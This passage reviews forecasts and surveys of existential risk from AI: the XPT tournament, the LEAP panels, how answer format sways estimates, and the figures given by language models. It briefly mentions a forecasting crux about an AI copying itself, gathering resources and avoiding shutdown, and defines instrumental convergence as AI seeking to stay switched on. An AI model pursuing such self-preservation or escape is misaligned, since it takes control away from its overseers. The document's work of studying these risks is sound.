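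The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if it kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so neither median represents experts or superforecasters in general.

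Weak engagement is less likely to explain the disagreement here, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, according to Karger, but they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. The concerned group would become less worried if years of progress did not produce such abilities, but they would still be far more worried than the sceptics.

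The two sides agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that at least one of a wider set of bad outcomes would happen within 1,000 years. These were extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population because AI pursued the wrong goals, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. Both the deadline and the list of outcomes had changed, so it is impossible to tell which did more to narrow the gap. Some sceptics may think AI is quite likely to make life miserable but very unlikely to kill everyone.

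Timing matters, however. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* explains that they also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals to extinction, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with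 several steps. Both groups appealed to history, so more facts about current AI systems were unlikely to settle the matter quickly.

### The first results

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (presumably counting each date as a separate question). *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did no better than the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend.

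Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
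| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. The superforecasters expected slower change in both fields, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate. These opposite results make the overall tie less surprising and less relevant to AI.

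The most accurate forecasters did not agree about existential risk, and the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The AI results still give some reason to doubt the superforecasters' very low figures, to the extent that those figures depended on expecting slow AI progress. But they are weak evidence about the later steps, such as whether a highly capable AI would be hostile or could kill everyone. The four tests of language and mathematics are also closely related, so the errors in forecasting them count as fewer than four independent mistakes. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

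### Forecasts from 2026

Since 2025, the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its ninth wave, from May and June 2026, asked about AI-related catastrophe with the same 10% threshold as the XPT. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

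The date also matches the XPT's, but the 12% from the XPT's domain experts did not depend on any assumption about progress. *Introducing LEAP* reports that, in an earlier wave, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%. If the risk in the remaining, intermediate cases is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk would be about 4% to 8%. This estimate is not very reliable because it mixes averages with medians and combines different waves, but even the 10% for rapid progress is below the XPT's 12%.

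LEAP's experts were probably less worried than the XPT's because the institute asked different specialists. Specialists are unlikely to have become less worried after AI progressed faster than they expected. About 30 AI experts answered the XPT question, in a tournament that recruited heavily from people concerned with existential risk. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, including 60 economists, 63 computer scientists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Unlike XPT participants, LEAP panellists also don't spend months debating their answers in teams.

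Superforecasters have come to expect more from AI. In the first wave, their most common forecast was that AI would be the technology of the decade. By the eighth, it was that AI would be the technology of the century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It is less clear whether they have also raised their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, because the institute's written summary of the ninth wave gives no superforecaster medians for that question. The summary does give medians for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster thought this 70% likely, and the median expert 62%.

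## How wording, answer format and choice of respondents change the estimate

### Percentages and "1 in X"

XPT participants gave their forecasts as percentages. The organisers put the same questions to 912 college graduates recruited through the online platform Prolific. The graduates' median for human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%, also between the superforecasters' and experts' medians.

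The organisers then asked the same people again, using a different form. It listed ten events and their probabilities, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in X to give each disaster a "1-in-X" chance. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for AI-caused extinction. These figures are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first answers.

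One explanation is that people overstate small probabilities when asked for a percentage. Someone who thinks extinction is conceivable but very unlikely may look for a low number between 0 and 100 and settle on 2 or 5. Ezra Karger, interviewed by Rodriguez and Harris, gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan told a podcast that she had to be an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI, and put it at about 15%.

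The other explanation is that the list of rare events pulled the answers down. When Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, in which case neither 1 in 30 million nor 2% was their real estimate.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because the format and the examples changed together. A better test would show some people the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and give others the "1 in X" form with only common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6). The "1 in X" form can also cause mistakes. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers sometimes think 1 in 700 is a higher risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who made this mistake would enter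 a larger X to indicate a higher risk.

People usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but give them too much weight once somebody asks about them, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post by Morris (2023) written with the Forecasting Research Institute. If so, merely asking about extinction could raise the estimate. A commenter on the post pointed out that 99.99994% of people would have to die for the population to fall below 5,000, the XPT's threshold for extinction. A forecaster who imagines 99.99% of people dying, which would leave 800,000 survivors, may give extinction the probability of this less extreme disaster.

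### Does this undermine the experts' figures?

If AI researchers responded to formats as the college graduates did, their median of 5% would mean very little. Katja Grace thinks this is unlikely. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. It is hard to see why that person would write 5%. This argument isn't decisive, since the graduates' median was also 5% before a change of format lowered it to 1 in 15 million.

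Grace's argument from the other answers is stronger. On the 2023 question about future AI advances, 47% of researchers gave 10% or more. If people who answer 5% are confused and really mean a minuscule risk, either many of these higher answers are confused too, or researchers' real estimates are mostly above 10% or close to zero, with few in between. Neither seems likely. Grace also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across other rare events, give similar or somewhat higher figures. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who consider the risk tiny have less reason to keep thinking about it.

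Karger said in September 2024 that the institute hadn't yet repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' answers give some support to this. Their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so the percentage format didn't stop them from giving tiny numbers. The AI experts' answers are less reassuring, with a median of 3% for 2100. Even if the other format lowered their answers by a factor of only 100, which is much smaller than the effect among the graduates, 3% would become 0.03%.

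Researchers would also need to find out which format gives better answers. They can't check this for extinction, but they can for rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings. Karger described an experiment of this kind led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts than others, though only a few hundred people had taken part. Accuracy on such events would be a better reason to choose a format than habit, but a format that works for bee stings may still fail for AI, because there are no past AI catastrophes for people to recall, even inaccurately.

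### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The AI Impacts surveys tested the effect of answer format on the researchers themselves, though with questions about dates rather than risk. Researchers asked for the chance of HLMI by fixed years put the 50% date 34 years away, while those asked when the chance would reach fixed levels put it 17 years away. The two forms are logically equivalent, because a person who sees a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked when the chance will reach 50%.

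Each person was randomly assigned one form, so the two groups are unlikely to have held such different opinions. Grace's team noticed this sensitivity in the early surveys and has kept both forms ever since, so that the results don't depend on one of them.

A 17-year difference in the expected date of HLMI may matter little for the estimated risk. If the chance of HLMI arriving were the same every year, the group with the later date would put the probability of arrival within 17 years at 29%, and the other group would put it at 50%. Within 100 years, the figures would be 87% and 98%. If the groups differed only in the expected date, their estimates of extinction within a century would therefore hardly differ. The survey's original risk question also assumes that HLMI will arrive.

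The result shows that even specialists answering questions about their own field don't have one fixed probability in mind that any reasonable question would bring out. How much this affects their answers about extinction is unknown, because respondents to those questions always give a probability and never, for example, the year in which they expect the cumulative risk to reach 5%.

### Similar questions, different respondents

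Several groups have answered something close to the 2023 survey's question about the chance that AI advances lead to extinction or equally permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers from an audience at Harvard University, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports answers from AI systems. A survey of AI safety leaders used a looser version of the question.

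| Respondents | Number | Changes to the question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | 1,321 | none | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | no mention of AI; "severe" left out; deadline of 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience before the event, March 2026 | 89 | assumes companies proceed largely unimpeded; seven ranges to choose from | in the 40–60% range |
| Language models, November 2026 | 241 | same wording; prompt also lists possible causes | 10% |

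The safety leaders were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on existential risk. They answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The question named no cause, so a nuclear war would count, and one respondent wrote that most of their probability came from roughly that kind of disaster. Respondents interpreted disempowerment differently. Some didn't count a future in which AI systems were in charge but human values still shaped what happened. Another respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

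The closest comparison is with the 2023 researchers given a 100-year deadline, whose median was also 5%. Most of the difference between them and the safety leaders probably comes from who was asked. People who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of reducing it, and the organisers acknowledged that their sample was probably unusually concerned. AI had also advanced for more than two years between the surveys, which may have raised the figure. But the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration also started with a median of 25%, for an outcome that didn't include disempowerment. So selecting worried people is enough to produce a figure this high, without any recent change of mind. The safety leaders' own answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

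### The Harvard audience

At the Harvard event, Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the talk. They had chosen to attend a talk on this book, and their answers to another question, worded exactly as in earlier polls, reflect that. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

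The answer options may have raised the estimates further. The lowest was "Under 5%", which covered both one in a million and 4%, while four of the seven ranges lay above 40%. People who are unsure often choose something near the middle of a list, and the middle option here, 40–60%, was also the median answer. The survey described it as roughly a coin flip. Kestin and Soares acknowledged that the ranges, and the added assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, made comparison with the researchers difficult. The assumption excludes government intervention, so people who expect governments to step in could give a much higher answer than to the original question without contradicting themselves.

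After a 13-minute talk, a longer conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and questions from the audience, the median rose to the 60–80% range. The 70% given in the paper's abstract is just the midpoint of that range. Most people (54 of 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs. Some of those who raised theirs may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Even so, an hour's discussion moved many estimates, whereas four months of debate in the XPT had moved the experts and superforecasters very little.

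Newcomers' estimates moved the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine gave a higher range afterwards and none gave a lower one. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none gave a higher range and two gave a lower one. Many newcomers probably had no settled figure, so their answers depended heavily on what they had just heard.

### Familiarity with AI safety

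For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the survey that linked concern about AI to familiarity with safety concepts, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 replied, about two-thirds of them academics. They rated their knowledge of ideas such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of this idea or knew only the name. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if the 63% is, since at least 37% knew more than the name.)

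The link between familiarity and concern partly reflects who was in the sample. The safety researchers, about a tenth of the respondents, came mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. People apply to such programmes because they are worried about AI, and then learn the vocabulary there. The safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) for the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. In the Harvard audience, familiarity did not correlate significantly with the estimates before the event. Nearly everyone there was interested enough in the danger to attend, whether or not they had read much about it.

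Field asked for agreement with statements rather than probabilities, and wording still mattered. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both, assuming nearly everyone rated both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But a journalist who quoted only the first figure would give readers the opposite impression from one who quoted only the second.

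### Language models

The language models' median estimate was 10%, twice that of the human researchers, and their answers varied far less. The middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models learned from overlapping text, which probably includes the published surveys, so the 241 models' answers are far from independent and aren't evidence that the true risk is near 10%. The models referred to polls, experts, forecasters or similar authorities in 18% of the explanations that accompanied their answers. Kauk concluded that the 10% figure is probably an average of what people have written, modified by the way developers train models to respond.

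More expensive models gave higher figures, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. But newer models, which are also generally more capable, gave no higher figures than older ones, and extra reasoning time hardly changed the estimates. So although price is a rough guide to capability, the higher figures may not be better informed. The prompt may also have had some influence, because it included the survey question along with descriptions of four ways AI could cause a catastrophe, while the researchers' question had no such list.

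### A predicted vote reported as a probability

Even when a survey's question and answers are sound, a report can misstate the results. In an early wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. It asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. On average, they predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute's first report mistakenly presented these predicted shares as the probabilities that experts gave to each scenario.

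The share of panellists an expert expects to choose a scenario can differ from the probability the expert gives that scenario. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance of happening and that 95% of panellists would recognise it if it did. If progress is slower, the expert expects 15% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario anyway, because people judge progress differently. The expected share is then 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15% = 23%, although the expert's probability is 10%. Other beliefs could produce the same 23% from a higher probability, so readers cannot recover the probabilities from the published shares.

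Readers pointed this out in November 2025. They also objected that a scenario could be the closest match without most of its details coming true. The institute corrected the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The correction affects any calculation that uses the shares as weights. The rough figure of 4% to 8% for LEAP's overall risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 came from such a calculation, so it is no longer reliable. If the risk under moderate progress lies between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress, we can say only that the overall risk is also between 2% and 10%.
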